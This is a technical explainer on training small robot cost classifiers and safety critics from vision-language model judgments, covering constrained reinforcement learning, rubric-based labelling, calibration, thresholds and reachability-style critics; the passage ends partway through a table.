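# Distilling vision-language safety judgments into fast learned robot cost models

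## What is a learned cost model, and why train one on a vision-language model's judgments?

A learned cost model is a neural network that takes a robot's camera image, and sometimes the robot's next action, and outputs a cost, which is a number that is higher when the situation is less safe. Engineers need this number when they train robots by reinforcement learning, in which a program improves by trial and error using numerical feedback. One way to get it is to have a large vision-language model (VLM), which takes images and text and outputs text, judge a sample of camera frames, and then train a small network to reproduce those judgments.

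A household robot reaches across a counter for a mug, and its forearm comes within a centimetre of a wine glass. A contact sensor outputs zero until the arm touches the glass, by which time the glass is falling. A person watching through the robot's camera would have objected a second or two earlier. The cost model has to assign a number to the risk that person would notice, and do so at every step of a training run that may last millions of steps.

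### Reward under a budget

The standard formalism is the constrained Markov decision process (CMDP). An ordinary Markov decision process describes a task by its states s, the available actions a, the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to the next, and a reward r. The constrained version adds a cost c and a budget d. Training then looks for a policy π, meaning a rule for choosing actions, that solves:

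maximise E[ Σₜ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜ) ]  subject to  E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

E is the average over the episodes that the policy produces, and the discount factor γ, usually just below 1, makes later steps count for less. *Seeing Before Colliding* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) trains a simulated racing car with a cost of 1 for every step of barrier contact and a budget of 25 over a 1,000-step episode. The constraint applies to the average, so one episode with 50 contact steps and another with none satisfy it because they average 25. A long-standing complaint about the method is that it lets individual episodes exceed the budget, and this complaint motivates the alternative in *ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026).

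A common way to solve the problem turns the constraint into a price. The policy maximises reward minus λ times cost, where λ is the Lagrange multiplier, and after each batch of experience the algorithm adjusts the price:

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J − d))

Here J is the measured cost and α is a small step size. The multiplier rises when the cost is over budget and falls when it is under. *SafeDojo* (2026), a method that trains robot policies inside a learned video simulator, uses α = 0.05 and a budget of d = 0.2, so a batch with an average cost of 0.6 raises the multiplier by 0.02 and a batch averaging 0.1 lowers it by 0.005. The designer chooses how much cost to tolerate, and the weight of cost relative to reward is adjusted during training.

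All of this depends on c because it is the only term in the calculation that represents harm. If c stays at zero when the forearm passes very close to the glass, training won't discourage the robot from moving that close to glasses.

### Where costs usually come from

Most published work takes the cost from a simulator. The clearest example for present purposes involves a vision-language-action model (VLA), a robot policy that turns camera images and a language instruction into actions. Most VLAs learn by imitating demonstrations, as Li, Yin and colleagues (2026) explain in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, a survey, and the imitation objective contains no cost term at all. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeVLA*, added one. They took a VLA that already worked in simulated homes and trained it further as a CMDP on three tasks: finding an object, picking one up, and doing both in sequence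 ("fetch"). The robot incurs a cost of 1 for each violation of five kinds:

- getting stuck or colliding in a tight corner
- hitting something it saw earlier but no longer has in view
- disturbing fragile items that stand close together
- destabilising a precariously placed object, such as a knife on a table edge
- touching dangerous equipment

The comparison policy, FLaRe, was trained with reinforcement learning for task success alone. Its average cost per episode was 12.4 for finding, 7.1 for picking up and 43.4 for fetching, compared with 1.9, 0.4 and 8.1 for SafeVLA, which also had slightly higher success rates. The headline 83.58% reduction matches the drop in the sum of the three costs, so it mostly reflects the fetch task. Zhang and colleagues also tried replacing the adaptive multiplier with fixed penalty weights, but every weight that kept the cost within the limit led to a lower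 success rate.

Constrained training works well when the costs are good, but these costs require detailed information about the scene. The corner rule needs a map of which floor points the robot can reach. The fragile-items rule needs the position of every movable object and a list of those whose state has changed. To find precarious objects, the simulator pushes each object in the scene slightly, runs the physics forward, records which ones moved, and puts everything back. Nobody can do this in a real kitchen. All five rules also assign a cost only after a collision or a change in an object's state, so a near miss with the wine glass adds no cost. Tetteh and Fleming make the same criticism of simulator costs in general, and at racing speed a signal that begins with the collision comes too late to prevent it.

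Hand-written distance formulas give earlier warning. In a toy driving task, Tayal and Nambi define a safety margin as the distance to the nearest obstacle minus a required clearance of 0.3 units. The margin shrinks steadily as the car approaches. But the formula needs the obstacle's position, which a camera does not directly supply. It also gives a cushion and a wine glass the same margin at the same distance, and someone would have to write another formula to cover a knife.

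Human labels can capture distance as well as the difference between cushion and glass, but they are expensive to collect frame by frame. Tayal and Nambi note that dense per-step safety labels generally do not exist for camera-based tasks. Unsafe examples from real hardware are also scarce, because each one risks breaking something. *SafeDojo* took all of its unsafe examples from simulation, with 750 collision trajectories and 750 collision-free ones for each of four groups of tasks. It then adapted to a real arm using only collision-free demonstrations.

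### What a vision-language judge adds

A VLM needs only an image and a question, and its training on web-scale images and text covers many things that break, burn or tip over. An engineer can ask it whether anything fragile is at risk without a map, an object list or a physics engine. Tayal and Nambi do almost exactly this, turning each of SafeVLA's five hazards into a question for a VLM about the robot's camera view.

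In *Assessing Vision-Language Models for Early Prediction of Unsafe Situations in Robotics*, Farooq, Arrieta and colleagues (2026) tested how well three general-purpose VLMs classify 34,912 labelled frames from recorded robot navigation as safe, potentially unsafe or unsafe. Qwen classified the current state best overall, while InternVL gave better early warnings in several configurations. The VLM that best classifies the current frame is therefore not necessarily the best at warning of danger in advance.

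The obstacle to using such a judge directly is speed. *VLM-AR3L* (2026), a study of VLM-generated rewards, reports 0.38 seconds per query for a model of about 4 billion parameters, a small model by current standards. SafeVLA's shorter training runs last 15 million steps. At one query per step, a single copy of that model would need about 66 days, or roughly eight days if eight copies shared the work perfectly. Batching would shorten this, and a larger judge or a longer prompt would lengthen it. On a physical robot, the delay also makes the judgments out of date. The racing car runs at 25 control steps per second, so an answer that takes 0.38 seconds describes a scene nine or ten steps old.

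*Code as Reward* (Venuto, Islam and colleagues, 2024) addresses the same obstacle for rewards by having the VLM write a program that computes the reward, so that training runs the program instead of the VLM. This is attractive when a short program can compute the quantity, but a short program probably can't detect from pixels that a glass is about to tip.

### Distillation, and four arrangements to keep apart

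The alternative is to train a small network on the large one's answers. This has been standard in machine learning since Hinton, Vinyals and Dean trained small "student" networks to match the output probabilities of large "teacher" networks in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network* (2015). Those probabilities carry more information than bare labels because they include the probability the large network assigned to each wrong answer. For robots, the teacher is the judge, which usually gives a verdict or a few scores instead of a full set of probabilities, so the student has less to learn from than in the original method.

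*RL-VLM-F* (2024) trains a reward function in the same way, using a VLM's choices about which of two images is closer to the goal. This is evidence that a model can learn from VLM judgments, but it is little evidence that the method works for safety, where the frames that matter are rare and a wrong label can do more harm.

Papers describe quite different systems in similar words, and a result for one need not hold for another. There are four arrangements.

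The VLM can score each new frame during training, with its score used directly as the cost. This avoids the errors a student model would make in copying the VLM, but every frame takes the VLM's full inference time.

**A frozen similarity score.** This uses an older and much lighter kind of VLM, of which CLIP is the best known. It has one encoder for images and one for text, and training has placed matching images and captions close together in a shared space. The score is the cosine of the angle between the two encodings:

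sim(o, l) = ⟨F_I(o), F_L(l)⟩ / (‖F_I(o)‖ ‖F_L(l)‖)

where F_I(o) encodes the image o and F_L(l) the sentence l. Rocamonde, Montesinos and colleagues (2023), in *Vision-Language Models are Zero-Shot Reward Models for Reinforcement Learning*, used CLIP in this way to produce rewards. Tetteh and Fleming turned the idea to cost by scoring each frame against descriptions of danger such as a racing car about to hit a barrier. The text encodings are computed once, which leaves one image encoding and a small dot product per step.

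The score's main advantage is that it takes little compute, but *Preference VLM* (2025) describes it as often too coarse for fine-grained tasks like manipulation. Tetteh and Fleming claim that the score rises before a collision, which lets the multiplier act early. On a held-out driving test, their method cut the share of episodes with costs over four times the budget from 41% to 26%. Their racing results give this explanation less support. On the hardest track, adding the early-warning term to the multiplier moved average cost from 40.7 to 40.2, far less than the variation between runs. The large drop, to 22.5, came with a filter that gives less weight to frames on which CLIP is uncertain, and the filter also halved the reward. Later work is openly sceptical. *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (2026) is subtitled "Safety Gains Without Anticipation", and *It Is Not Seeing the Hazard*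 (2026) is subtitled "A Frozen Vision-Language Safety Score Measures Its Caption Bank".

A **distilled cost classifier** is a small network that learns from the judge's labels to score the current frame, or the frame and the proposed action, as safe or unsafe. *SafeDojo* shows one possible design. Its safety head is a compact image-feature encoder followed by a few layers that also receive the next eight actions, and it outputs a probability of contact for each action. Its labels are simulator contacts, so it is evidence about how to design the network but not about learning from a VLM.

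In a **distilled safety critic**, the student predicts future safety from the present state and action, as the critic in ShieldVLA does. Suppose the forearm is ten centimetres from the glass but moving quickly towards it. A classifier whose labels describe only the current frame can correctly output "safe", but a critic should already output a warning, because this action in this state will break the glass.

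### Ranking, calibration, and the two kinds of error

Suppose a cost model gives each of six frames from the kitchen a score between 0 and 1. The two truly unsafe frames get 0.9 and 0.4, and the four safe ones get 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1.

With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the model flags the frames at 0.9 and 0.6. The frame at 0.6 is a false alarm, because the state is safe. The model misses the unsafe frame at 0.4. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 removes the miss but keeps the false alarm. In general, lowering the threshold reduces misses but increases false alarms, so researchers often report a measure that does not depend on the threshold.

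That measure is AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), the chance that a random unsafe frame scores higher than a random safe one. The example has eight pairs of one unsafe and one safe frame. The unsafe frame at 0.9 scores higher than all four safe frames, and the one at 0.4 scores higher than three, so the AUROC is 7/8, or 0.875. Guessing gives 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

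AUROC measures only how the scores are ordered, which is a limitation when they are summed and compared with a budget. The six scores add up to 2.5, somewhat more than the two unsafe frames that occurred. Halving every score leaves AUROC at 0.875 but lowers the total to 1.25. With a budget of 1.5, the original scores correctly show a violation, but the halved scores put the same behaviour within budget, so the multiplier can fall.

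Calibration fixes this by rescaling the raw scores so that, among frames scored 0.3, about 30% are unsafe. A common method fits two numbers, a and b, so that the probability of danger given a raw score x is σ(ax + b), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When a is positive, the frames stay in the same order, so calibration can correct a budget but doesn't improve a poor ranking.

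### Three gaps

A distilled cost model can fail in three places, and a good number for one of them says little about the others.

The VLM may misjudge the actual scene, for example by missing a transparent glass in the frame. Measuring these errors requires ground truth from simulator states, sensors or careful human labels.

The student network's outputs may differ from the VLM's judgments. For example, the VLM may flag a glass that the student misses because the stem is only two pixels wide in its low-resolution input. Measuring this gap requires only more labels from the VLM, so it is the easiest gap to report and the easiest to mistake for a measure of accuracy.

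Suppose the judge labels each frame safe or unsafe and is wrong on 10% of frames. A student that copies the judge perfectly is also wrong on 10%. If the student disagrees with the judge on 5% of frames, its error rate is between 5% and 15%. The rate is 5% if every disagreement corrects one of the judge's mistakes, and 15% if every disagreement adds a new one.

That arithmetic holds only for frames like the labelled ones, and later scenes may differ, for example because the kitchen or camera has changed. Reinforcement learning creates the same problem even in a fixed kitchen, because the policy keeps changing and reaches states that the robot had never visited when the judge's labels were collected. The policy also moves towards states with low predicted cost, including any that the student wrongly rates as low-cost.

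## How is a small cost classifier trained on those judgments?

Training a cost classifier starts with unlabelled camera recordings. Engineers give the recorded frames to the judge, convert its answers into labels, fit a small network to those labels, and choose the score at which the network should raise an alarm. Tayal and Nambi publish the labelling steps in detail, including the prompts and weights. The best-documented networks were trained on labels from other sources, in one case a simulator's contact records and in another a researcher's hand labels.

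### Collecting frames close to an accident

Suppose every safe frame in the training set shows the forearm at least 30 centimetres from the wine glass, and every unsafe frame shows it touching the glass. A network could place the boundary between safe and unsafe at 1, 15 or 29 centimetres, and all three fit the data equally well. Adding near-misses to the training set narrows the range of possible boundaries, provided the judge can distinguish a gap of 2 centimetres from a gap of 20.

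Good policies rarely produce near-misses, so engineers collect training data from weaker policies. In TurtleBot-Nav, one of Tayal and Nambi's tasks, a simulated wheeled robot has to drive to a coloured ball without entering a cylindrical obstacle. Tayal and Nambi recorded 256 episodes of 100 steps each from a policy trained only to imitate demonstrations. Its violation rate was about 41%, so the 25,600 frames included many dangerous ones.

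Collecting this data is harder on real hardware. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) wanted to stop a robot arm from spilling an open bag of Skittles. They recorded 1,300 trajectories: 1,000 with random movements, 150 in which an operator picked the bag up cleanly, and 150 in which the operator spilled some while picking it up. Spilled Skittles cost almost nothing, but someone collecting the same data for wine glasses would probably use plastic ones or a simulator, and would then need to check that the judge scores the substitutes as it would real glasses.

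### Putting the frames to the judge

Tayal and Nambi prompt the VLM with rubrics, each of which names one hazard and describes what particular scores look like. For PROXIMITY in TurtleBot-Nav, 0.0 means that any obstacle is distant or absent, 0.3 that one is visible but small, 0.6 that it fills a noticeable part of the frame, and 1.0 that it dominates the frame. They argue against asking for a single safety rating from 1 to 10 because one number mixes distance, direction and room to manoeuvre, and because a VLM uses the scale differently from one scene to the next. Their judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, is an openly available model with about 8 billion parameters, and it returns all five scores in one reply.

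| Rubric | Question about the frame | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| PROXIMITY | How close is the nearest obstacle? | 5 |
| HEADING | Is the robot moving toward it? | 4 |
| CONTACT | Is the robot touching it now? | 5 |
| OCCLUSION | How much of it is hidden? | 2 |
| CLEARANCE | How much room is left to manoeuvre? | 3 |

Tayal and Nambi set the weights by hand, as whole numbers from 1 to 5, according to how much they expected each hazard to contribute to a real violation. The weighted sum of the scores is a raw severity ρ between 0 and 19. Separate scores make errors easier to fix, because an engineer can see which rubric gave a wrong score on a frame and edit only that rubric.

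The published prompts also show how easily such a design goes wrong. In the TurtleBot-Nav prompt, a score of 1.0 means danger, but in the prompt for a toy driving task it means that no obstacle is visible. The household prompt has a BLIND_SPOT rubric about objects the robot saw earlier but can no longer see, which is impossible to score from a single frame. It also opens with a sentence stating that the simulator has already detected a collision or violation. That may suit a frame taken at the moment of an accident, but it is false for ordinary frames and could well raise their scores, so anyone reusing the prompt should remove it.

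### From five scores to a safety margin

A severity of 7.8 out of 19 has no obvious meaning. To give it one, Tayal and Nambi use a single bit of ground truth per episode, which records whether anything unsafe happened. They copy this bit to every frame in the episode and fit a logistic curve:

P(unsafe | ρ) = σ(aρ + b)

margin = −(aρ + b)

The margin is positive for safe frames and negative for unsafe ones. The cost is the size of the violation, max(0, −margin).

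If the judge scores a frame 0.6 for PROXIMITY, 0.6 for HEADING, 0.3 for CONTACT, 0 for OCCLUSION and 0.3 for CLEARANCE, the weighted scores are 3.0, 2.4, 1.5, 0 and 0.9, which add up to a severity of 7.8. With illustrative values of a = 0.5 and b = −4, the margin is −(3.9 − 4) = 0.1, so the frame is barely safe and its cost is zero. If the robot then turns to face the obstacle and HEADING rises to 1.0, severity rises to 9.4, the margin falls to −0.7, and the cost becomes 0.7. The margin changes sign at a severity of 8, which is −b/a.

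This stage fits two scalars, a and b, and does not train an image classifier. Its only input is ρ, so the 8-billion-parameter judge must still process each new frame before the formula can be applied. The safety critic is the network that learns from pixels, with the margins as its training signal.

The paper gives two accounts of when the judge runs. Its training algorithm queries the judge on every new batch of rollouts, but its compute appendix describes labels as computed before training or cached during data collection. The reported times fit the second account better. Labelling the 25,600 TurtleBot-Nav frames took about 26 minutes on eight GPUs. At that rate, labelling all 12 million steps of policy training would take more than eight days, but the whole training run took about eight hours, so fresh queries can't have covered every frame. A small network trained on the labelled frames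 could cover the rest, since it would need little compute to assign a margin to each new frame.

Copying the episode's label to every frame also changes what the curve estimates. If the robot hits the cylinder at step 90, all 100 frames count as unsafe, including the first, when the cylinder may be metres away. The fit therefore estimates the chance that a frame comes from an episode containing an accident, rather than the chance that the frame itself is dangerous. Harmless frames with low severity appear under both labels, which flattens the curve and pulls margins towards zero. The fit can handle the toy driving prompt's reversed scale because the fitted value of *a* is negative, but it would not work for a prompt whose rubrics used scales running in opposite directions.

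### Rewriting the rubrics from wrongly ordered pairs

Calibration can't correct a bad ordering, so Tayal and Nambi add a loop that revises the rubrics before training. They score a sample of frames weighted towards dangerous ones, then look for pairs in which the unsafe frame received a safer margin than the safe frame. They give each pair and the current rubrics to a larger VLM, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, and ask it for one new criterion that would have ordered the pair correctly, with a weight and a description of each level. The program merges proposals that share a name, counts how many pairs produced each one, and adds the most common to the rubrics. The judge then rescores the sample with the expanded rubrics.

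On TurtleBot-Nav, 30 pairs produced two additions, OBSTACLE_EDGE_PROXIMITY (proposed 17 times, weight 4) and OBSTACLE_OVERLAP (proposed 13 times, weight 5). They address a failure in which the robot drives inside the simulated cylinder, where the camera no longer shows anything that looks like an obstacle, so the worst frames can come out as safe. For household navigation, the same model produced OBSTRUCTION (23 votes) and OBSTACLE_PROXIMITY (15 votes) from 40 pairs.

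Tayal and Nambi take the similarity between the two sets as a sign that the loop generalises. It may also mean that the larger model tends to propose another distance criterion whatever the frames show. Under their own guidelines, no two rubrics should rest on the same evidence, but PROXIMITY, CONTACT and the two TurtleBot-Nav additions all depend heavily on how near the obstacle looks. These four rubrics account for 19 of the 28 available points, whereas PROXIMITY and CONTACT accounted for 10 of 19 before the additions. On 160 sampled frames, the additions raised the judge's AUROC from 0.51 to 0.61, which is still much closer to guessing (0.5) than to a perfect ranking (1.0).

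The loop can pick the wrong pairs because the algorithm, as written, labels frames "safe" or "unsafe" by the episode's outcome. An early frame with a clear floor counts as unsafe if the robot crashes later, and a close pass counts as safe if the robot doesn't crash. The judge may have ranked those two frames correctly, in which case the larger model would generate a criterion that reverses a correct judgment. Labeling frames individually would avoid this, and a person could label a few dozen pairs in an afternoon.

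The loop also checks the judge. A 2-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-VL gave the same score on all five rubrics for any given frame, so five rubrics provided no more information than one. The remedy in that case is a larger judge, since adding rubrics before then would help little.

### Spreading one label over an episode

Copying an episode's label to all of its frames blames the harmless ones along with the rest. Low and Kumar (2025), in *TRACES*, train a model to divide the blame. It gives each step t a score p_t between 0 and 1, and the product of the scores is the estimated probability that the whole trajectory is safe:

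P(safe) = p₀ × p₁ × … × p_{T−1}

The classifier scores each step of a trajectory, and the product of the scores is the predicted probability that the whole trajectory is safe. For example, four steps with scores of 1, 0.9, 0.5 and 1 give a probability of 0.45. Training compares only this product with the trajectory's single safe/unsafe label, using cross-entropy, the standard loss for classification. After training, each step's cost is the negative logarithm of its score. The costs in this example are 0, 0.11, 0.69 and 0, so the third step accounts for most of the total.

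The model can find the third step because it trains on thousands of trajectories. Reaching across the counter occurs in both safe and unsafe episodes, so giving that movement a low score would also lower the predicted safety of the safe episodes and raise the loss. A forearm swinging into a glass occurs only in unsafe episodes, so giving it a low score reduces the loss.

Since no score can exceed 1, the probability of safety can fall but never rise. This suits irreversible damage such as broken glass, but it suits a near-miss less well, because an observer who saw the arm pull back in time might call the episode safe.

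Low and Kumar aim for at least 90% of trajectories to be safe, so they set the budget for average total cost at −log 0.9, or about 0.105. The four-step trajectory above has a total cost of 0.80, which far exceeds this budget. Leaving aside the discount factor, the budget is slightly stricter than the 90% target. For example, two trajectories with safety probabilities of 1.0 and 0.8 meet the target because they average 0.9, but their average cost of 0.112 exceeds the budget.

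They also tried a more direct model that learns a cost for each step and one overall budget, and computes the probability of safety from the budget minus the total cost. Adding the same amount to the budget and the total cost leaves every prediction unchanged, so the labels don't determine either number. With a true budget of 25, policies trained on that model had an average cost of about 100 on HalfCheetah and 284 on Hopper, two simulated running robots. Policies trained on the product model averaged 22 and 17, and their average cost stayed under 25 on all twelve control tasks.

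The timing of the learned cost depends on what the label means. In these experiments, the label recorded whether a trajectory's total cost exceeded 25, so the learned cost peaked around the moment the running total passed 25, usually within the next five steps, with smaller spikes at other costly steps. To place the peak, the model needs to track what has already happened, which it does in a summary vector that it updates at every step and that the policy also receives. If the label instead recorded whether anything broke, the learned cost should peak at the breakage or just after it, which is late for a warning.

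Low and Kumar also retrain the model as the policy changes, using a mix of old and newly labelled trajectories. They choose which trajectories to label by how uncertain the model's score is relative to the size of that score. Labelling only these gave about the same results as labelling every trajectory. An earlier method, RLSF, also uses trajectory labels to identify which parts of a trajectory were unsafe, but it needs the budget in advance.

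All of this used labels from a script and numerical state readings instead of images. With a VLM as the judge, one verdict per episode could replace a hundred verdicts on frames. But the VLM would then have to assess a whole video or a set of stills, and a single wrong answer would mislabel the entire episode.

### Hard labels, soft scores and preferences

Once the judge has answered, the engineer still has to decide what the student should predict.

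A hard label reduces each answer to safe or unsafe. If y is 1 for an unsafe frame and p is the student's predicted probability, the cross-entropy loss is

−[ y log p + (1 − y) log(1 − p) ]

Hard labels are simple and don't depend on the judge using its scale consistently, but they discard how close each judgment was to the threshold. Frames with margins of 0.01 and 5 receive the same label, while a frame at −0.01 receives the opposite one.

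A soft label, where y is a probability instead of 0 or 1, keeps the gradation in the judgments. The same loss still works and is smallest when p equals y. In the earlier example, the student would learn probabilities of about 0.48 and 0.67 for the two frames instead of 0 and 1. Alternatively, the student can predict the margin directly and train on the squared difference. The drawback is that the student also learns to reproduce any noise in the scores.

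Tayal and Nambi provide some evidence that graded labels aren't always better than two-valued ones, although they trained a critic, not a classifier. They replaced the graded margin with a two-valued signal, +1 for safe and −5 for a collision, and kept the rest of the system the same. They counted a run as successful if it reached the goal without any violation. On TurtleBot-Nav, the graded margin produced more success than the two-valued signal (0.54 against 0.31) but also more cost (6.90 against 2.80). A tabletop reaching task showed the same pattern. In household fetching, the graded margin produced less success (0.49 against 0.60) and less cost (5.50 against 7.14). It did better on both measures only in household navigation, where the differences were small. The experiment also changed the source of the labels, since the two-valued signal came from collisions and the graded one from the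 VLM. A cleaner test would round the VLM's own scores to safe or unsafe and train on the results.

The third form is a preference, in which the judge sees two frames and says which is more dangerous. The usual way to learn from such answers is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each frame a cost c and sets

P(i is more dangerous than j) = σ(c_i − c_j)

The loss is −log σ(c_i − c_j) when the judge picks frame i. If the student currently assigns costs of 1.2 and 0.2, it gives that choice a probability of 0.73, and the loss is 0.31. If the judge had picked frame j, the loss would be 1.31, and training would raise c_j relative to c_i until their order reversed. *RL-VLM-F* brought VLM preferences into reward learning in 2024. Comparisons have an advantage there because a judge can often tell which of two images is better without a stable scale for scoring them.

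The preference loss depends only on differences between costs, so adding 0.01 to every cost leaves it unchanged. Reward learning can ignore this because adding a constant to the reward at every step of a fixed-length episode doesn't change which policy is best. But total cost has to stay under a budget, and over 1,000 steps the extra 0.01 adds 10 to the total. A student trained on preferences therefore needs some absolute labels afterwards to fix its zero point, and the logistic fit described above would work for this.

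Preferences are also wasteful when danger is rare. If 1% of frames are unsafe, only about 2% of random pairs contain an unsafe frame, and the judge compares two harmless scenes in the other 98%. Engineers would have to choose the pairs deliberately, for example by drawing one frame of each pair from the seconds before an accident.

### Building the student

Nakamura and colleagues show how little network the last step can require. They pass each camera image through DINOv2, an image encoder that other researchers had already trained on a large collection of pictures, and they leave its weights fixed. The encoder divides the image into 256 patches and describes each with 384 numbers. A network with two layers then maps this description to a signed score ℓ, positive for safe and negative for failure. It trains on the loss

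average over safe frames of max(0, δ − ℓ)  +  average over failure frames of max(0, δ + ℓ)

With δ = 1, a safe frame scored at 0.4 adds 0.6 to its average, a failure frame with the same score adds 1.4, and a safe frame scored at 1.5 adds nothing. Without δ, the network could bring the loss to zero by outputting zero for every frame. Averaging safe and failure frames separately keeps the many ordinary frames from outweighing the spills.

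Once a frame's score is on the right side of δ, its exact value no longer affects the loss, so very safe frames can get widely different scores. Nakamura and colleagues compress the output to between −1 and 1 before using it. The compressed output is usable as a margin, but an engineer would need to calibrate it before summing it against a budget.

One author labelled all 1,300 trajectories by hand in about two and a half hours, or roughly seven seconds each. The labelling was this fast because a spill can't be undone, so the labeller had to mark only one frame in each trajectory, and every frame from then on counted as a failure. Nakamura and colleagues suggest that VLMs could label visually obvious failures instead, but they did not try it.

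The same property would reduce the number of VLM queries needed. A program could ask about the middle frame, then about the middle of whichever half contains the change, and find the first failure in a 100-frame trajectory with about seven queries instead of 100. One wrong answer early in this search would mislabel dozens of frames, so the method suits obvious failures better than subtle ones. It doesn't work for near-misses, since a robot can move towards a glass and away again.

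A classifier that judges the current frame can give its warning late, as one of their experiments shows. In a simulated task, an arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking them over. In one recorded failure, the arm struck the red blocks about halfway through, but the classifier reported a failure only at the end, when they had fallen.

The student can give an earlier answer if it receives the robot's intended actions. *SafeDojo*'s safety head does this, predicting contact for each of the next eight actions. It has about 1 million parameters, compared with 7 billion for the policy and 14 billion for the video model. However, the head also needs scene features from the video model, and the 1 million figure doesn't account for producing them.

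The classifier's training set pairs each sequence of eight actions with eight contact labels from the simulator's records. The loss is cross-entropy, and it skips actions with no valid label, such as those past the end of an episode. Training took 20 passes over the data on a single GPU. The developers set aside 20% of the data for validation, splitting it by episode rather than by frame. Neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so a random split by frame would put near-copies of the training frames into the validation set and inflate the classifier's validation results. On held-out data, the classifier's AUROC was between 0.91 and 0.97 across four groups of tasks.

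Predicted future frames helped little. In a test on one task, 48% of episodes were successful and collision-free when the head used its usual inputs, compared with 36% when it used only predicted frames. Adding predicted frames to the usual inputs raised the rate to 50%, but overall task success fell from 60% to 58%. The current scene and planned actions seem to carry most of the useful information, although one task is not enough to be sure.

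*SafeDojo* averages the 16 highest predictions to get one cost per trajectory. If a 240-step trajectory has 16 steps at 0.9 and the rest at 0.02, the plain average is 0.08, which is within the budget of 0.2, but the average of the top 16 is 0.9. Using only the top 16 prevents a long safe stretch from averaging out a short collision. It also makes the result sensitive to a few false alarms, which matters more for a student with noisier labels.

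To distil a judge into this design, an engineer would mainly change those labels. The robot carries out eight actions, the judge scores the frame that follows each one, and the eight scores replace the contact records as targets. The network could stay as it is. The head would then learn to predict the judge's scores for future frames, and near-misses could count as costs, which contact records rule out. An AUROC above 0.9 would be harder to reach, though, because the judge's scores are not exact like the simulator's contact records.

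### Choosing a threshold

If the training algorithm adds up the student's probabilities and compares the total with a budget, the student may not need a threshold. It does need one for yes-or-no decisions, such as triggering an emergency stop or counting unsafe steps.

With calibrated probabilities, the relative harm of the two errors determines the threshold. Raising an alarm is worthwhile when the probability of danger exceeds

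harm of a false alarm / (harm of a false alarm + harm of a miss)

If a broken glass is 20 times as bad as an unnecessary stop, the threshold is 1/21, or just under 0.05. People who set it at 0.5 by default treat the two errors as equally bad.

Many training recipes break this rule without warning. Tayal and Nambi's logistic fit and the loss that Nakamura and colleagues use both weight the classes so that safe and unsafe frames count equally overall. This helps a model learn from rare events, but it inflates their predicted probabilities. If only 1% of frames are unsafe, a frame that the balanced fit puts at 0.5 has about a 1% chance of being unsafe. The correction is to add log(π/(1 − π)) to aρ + b, where π is the true share of unsafe frames. This term is −4.6 for a share of 1% but only −0.4 for a share near TurtleBot-Nav's 41%, so a developer who tests on data with many accidents could easily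 miss the problem until the robot becomes more careful and unsafe frames become rarer.

The frames used to choose the threshold should have labels from sensors or people, since the judge's own labels would hide its misses.

In practice people often try several values. Tayal and Nambi varied the cut-off δ on their critic, below which training stops pursuing reward and works on safety alone. On the toy driving task, raising δ from 0 to 0.05 cut the average cost from 4.24 to 0.82, and at 0.15 it was 0.08. Success went from 0.42 to 0.46 and then 0.41, which is within chance variation over 200 episodes, so a small safety buffer had little effect on success in that task. The best value differs between robots. Their settings range from 0.05 to 0.2 across five tasks, and they expect to retune δ on physical hardware. They also warn that where unsafe events are very rare, δ in effect becomes a hand-tuned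 number.

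## How is a safety critic trained on those judgments?

A robot can be certain to crash while its camera still shows clear floor. In one of their tests, Nakamura and colleagues used a simulated car that drives at a constant 1 metre per second and turns at up to 1.25 radians per second, so its tightest turn has a radius of 0.8 metres. If the car heads straight for the middle of a round obstacle half a metre in radius, the geometry implies that it must start its tightest turn at least about 0.52 metres from the obstacle's surface to avoid a collision. A judge looking at a frame from 0.4 metres away might well call it safe, since nothing has gone wrong yet. A cost classifier trained on that answer would then rate the car as safe when it can no longer avoid the crash.

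A safety critic is meant to close this gap by predicting future safety. It is trained on the judge's rubric scores for single frames and a record of which frame followed which. The judge doesn't have to predict the future, because the critic can learn what kinds of frames tend to come shortly before frames that the judge scored as dangerous.

### Adding up future cost

The more familiar kind of critic predicts the total discounted cost still to come. Training repeatedly moves its output towards

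Q_c = c + γ × (next Q_c)

where c is the present cost and next Q_c is the critic's own estimate for the following state and action. Because the target contains that estimate, a high cost spreads backwards through the recorded steps. The frame just before an accident gets a higher score, then the frame before that one, and so on.

Suppose the forearm is already moving towards the wine glass too fast to stop. It passes through three states with safety margins of 0.8, 0.3 and −0.5, and the last state repeats forever because the glass stays broken. The cost is the size of the violation, so the three costs are 0, 0 and 0.5. With γ = 0.9, the discounted total is 0.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 5 for the third state, 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 for the second and 0.9 × 4.5 = 4.05 for the first. The critic therefore gives a warning in the first state, two steps before the glass breaks.

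This total is easy to use in constrained training because the budget limits the same quantity. But it mixes severity with duration. Pressing on a cushion for 20 steps at a cost of 0.05 per step and striking a glass for two steps at 0.5 per step both add up to 1 before discounting. The total is also zero for every future without a violation, whether the arm clears the glass by a centimetre or a metre, so it doesn't show which of two safe actions leaves more room.

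### Tracking the worst margin to come

The other kind of critic comes from Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, a method in control theory for working out from which states a system can still avoid failure. The critic predicts the smallest safety margin that the robot will meet from now on. If ℓ is the present margin, the natural update is

Q = min(ℓ, next Q)

The worst margin from here on is the smaller of the present margin and the worst later one. This equation can have more than one solution. For a robot parked safely with a margin of 0.8, the next state is the same as the present one, so the equation becomes Q = min(0.8, Q). A value of 0.8 satisfies it, but so do 0.3 and −5. A network that starts with a wrong estimate could therefore keep it indefinitely.

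Both Nakamura and colleagues and Tayal and Nambi therefore use a discounted version:

Q = (1 − γ)ℓ + γ min(ℓ, next Q)

The first term always includes some of the present margin, so 0.8 is now the only solution for the parked robot. In general, each full round of updates multiplies the largest error by at most γ. In the chain that ends with the broken glass, the third state's value is 0.1 × (−0.5) + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.5. The second state's value is 0.1 × 0.3 + 0.9 × (−0.5) = −0.42, and the first state's is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × (−0.42) = −0.298.

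| | First state | Second state | Third state |
|---|---|---|---|
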